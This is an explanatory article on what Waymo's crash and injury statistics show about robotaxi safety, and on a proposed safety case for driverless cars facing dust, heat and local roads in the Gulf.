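Waymo's record of no serious crashes is strong evidence in Los Angeles and weaker evidence in Austin. In Atlanta, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate is above the human rate, so the record doesn't yet show that Waymo causes fewer serious crashes there. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had no serious crashes over their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where an average driver would have had about 1.2. But an average driver would still have had about a 30 per cent chance of having none over that distance.

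An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the overall result. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police than human drivers did. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and slightly higher than that of human drivers in a small sample from Austin. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer "on a limited scale" and the current data system inadequate for monitoring a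 large expansion.

Waymo's injury figures are some evidence that its safety performance transfers to new cities. Its injury rate varied only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the rate for human drivers varied from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Waymo that the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions.

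But all five areas are in the United States, and the comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways. According to an older version of the results, the cities then included had no appreciable snow, so Waymo could not compare itself with human drivers in snow. Phoenix does have dust storms, but Waymo doesn't report separate results for them. If, for illustration, 0.1 per cent of its 92.1 million miles in Phoenix were in dust, that would be about 148,000 kilometres. Even with no injury crashes over that distance, the upper limit on the injury-crash rate in dust would be about 20 per million kilometres.

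The average could also hide poor performance in dust. If Waymo's injury crash rate in that 0.1 per cent of driving were ten times the human average for Phoenix, those crashes would account for only about 0.02 of its overall rate of 0.56 per million miles. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such aggregate figures can serve as public relations that play down edge cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

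Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles. It also says that its crash results don't establish whether a system is "safe enough". It decides that before release, through its safety case.

### Human drivers in dust

If a self-driving vehicle had 1 injury crash per million kilometres in dust, regulators would need to know whether that was better or worse than human driving, particularly in Saudi Arabia, where human driving is the legal benchmark. But there are few data on human crash rates per kilometre in dust, because police can record that a crash happened in dust but traffic statistics rarely show how far people drove in it. Waymo had the same problem when it considered adjusting for time of day, because the distances available for human drivers were annual averages.

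A Gulf regulator could estimate how far people drive in dust by combining traffic counters with visibility meters on the same roads. Suppose police record 20 injury crashes in dust in a year. If people drove 10 million kilometres in dust that year, the rate is 2 crashes per million kilometres. The rate would be 4 if they drove 5 million kilometres and 1 if they drove 20 million, so a robotaxi with a rate of 2 could be twice as safe as human drivers or half as safe.

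The comparison should use the same visibility bands for robotaxis and human drivers. Otherwise, a robotaxi that drives only in thin dust would look safer than people who also drive in thick dust. The regulator also has to choose which human drivers to compare them with. Critics cited by Infobae say that comparisons with the average driver include old cars and distracted people, and so mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking.

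Waymo cites some evidence against this objection from a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than recent models, so newer cars explained little of the difference. The comparison still includes distracted drivers. For its own collision-avoidance tests, Waymo uses a stricter benchmark, which models an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. In dust, a strict benchmark would also assume the driver slows down enough to stop within the distance they can see.

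### A safety case for the Gulf

No single measure is enough, so a developer has to combine several in a safety case. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for evaluating driverless products, sets out what a safety case should cover and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum test distance. It also calls for developers to monitor whether the claims in the case remain true after the cars enter service.

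Suppose one claim in the case is that a car can avoid pedestrians in dust, and the evidence is that it detects a mannequin at 60 metres. The developer then has to explain why real pedestrians are no harder to detect, and why the car's speed lets it stop within 60 metres.

The table outlines a safety case for Gulf driving. Its thresholds are proposals, not requirements of UL 4600 or of any regulator.

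| | Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it | Trigger for retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | When visibility is 200 m or more, the car can stop within the distance at which it detects a pedestrian in dark clothes | Detection distances for mannequins in at least 20 storms, with visibility measured independently of the car | The car detects a mannequin too late to stop from its chosen speed | New sensors, a retrained perception network, a new city or a different kind of dust |
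| Heat | In 50°C air and full sun, the car reacts at most 0.1 seconds later than on a mild day | An eight-hour chamber test of the whole car, with lamps, dusty cooling fins and a heavy computing load, then logs from one summer | A longer delay, or a sensor that shuts down while the car is moving | A new computer or cooling system, more demanding software or hotter weather than in the test |
| Roads | The car gets through local roundabouts and U-turns without relying on anyone else to prevent a crash | 3,000 supervised manoeuvres at places absent from the training data, without such help | A safety driver or another road user has to prevent a crash | A new district, a changed road layout or a retrained planner |
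| Safe stopping | When dust or a fault takes the car outside its limits, it recognises this and gets out of traffic | 300 successful stops, in natural dust and with injected faults | A missed alarm, or a stop in a traffic lane when the car could have reached a safer place | A change to the monitor, map or remote assistance, or several cars stopping in traffic at once |

The numbers of trials come from the zero-failure bound. With no failures, 3,000 manoeuvres give an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 1,000, and 300 stops give one in 100. These limits apply only if the trials are varied, because 300 stops at one lay-by would mostly repeat the same test. After a failure, the developer should find the cause, fix it and repeat the trials with the new software.

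Even after twenty storms without a late detection, the upper limit on the share of storms with one would be 14 per cent. That might justify starting with a few cars at low speed, but not a large fleet. By the 3/n limit, 40,000 kilometres in dust without an injury crash is still compatible with an average of three such crashes in the next 40,000. A regulator could therefore let the fleet's distance in dust grow in stages and review the record after each one.

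Retesting doesn't have to wait for a crash. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 because of concerns about construction zones, even though federal data showed no related incidents in Phoenix at the time, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

Operators in the Gulf have published little that a regulator could enter in the table:

- **Dust:** They don't appear to have published detection distances or visibility limits, and Dubai's 4 million kilometres have no breakdown by weather.
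- **Heat:** Driverless cars worked through the summer of 2026 in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which is evidence against widespread overheating. The operators have not released logs of temperatures, delays or sensor shutdowns.
- **Roads:** Autogo has described how its cars learned to deal with roundabouts and speed bumps in Abu Dhabi, but hasn't given a failure rate. Dubai's distance and trip totals don't include interventions by safety drivers.
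- **Safe stopping:** No figures for missed alarms, false stops or stopping places in the Gulf appear to be public. The closest evidence comes from Waymo's flood recall in the United States, where a car detected the water and kept going.
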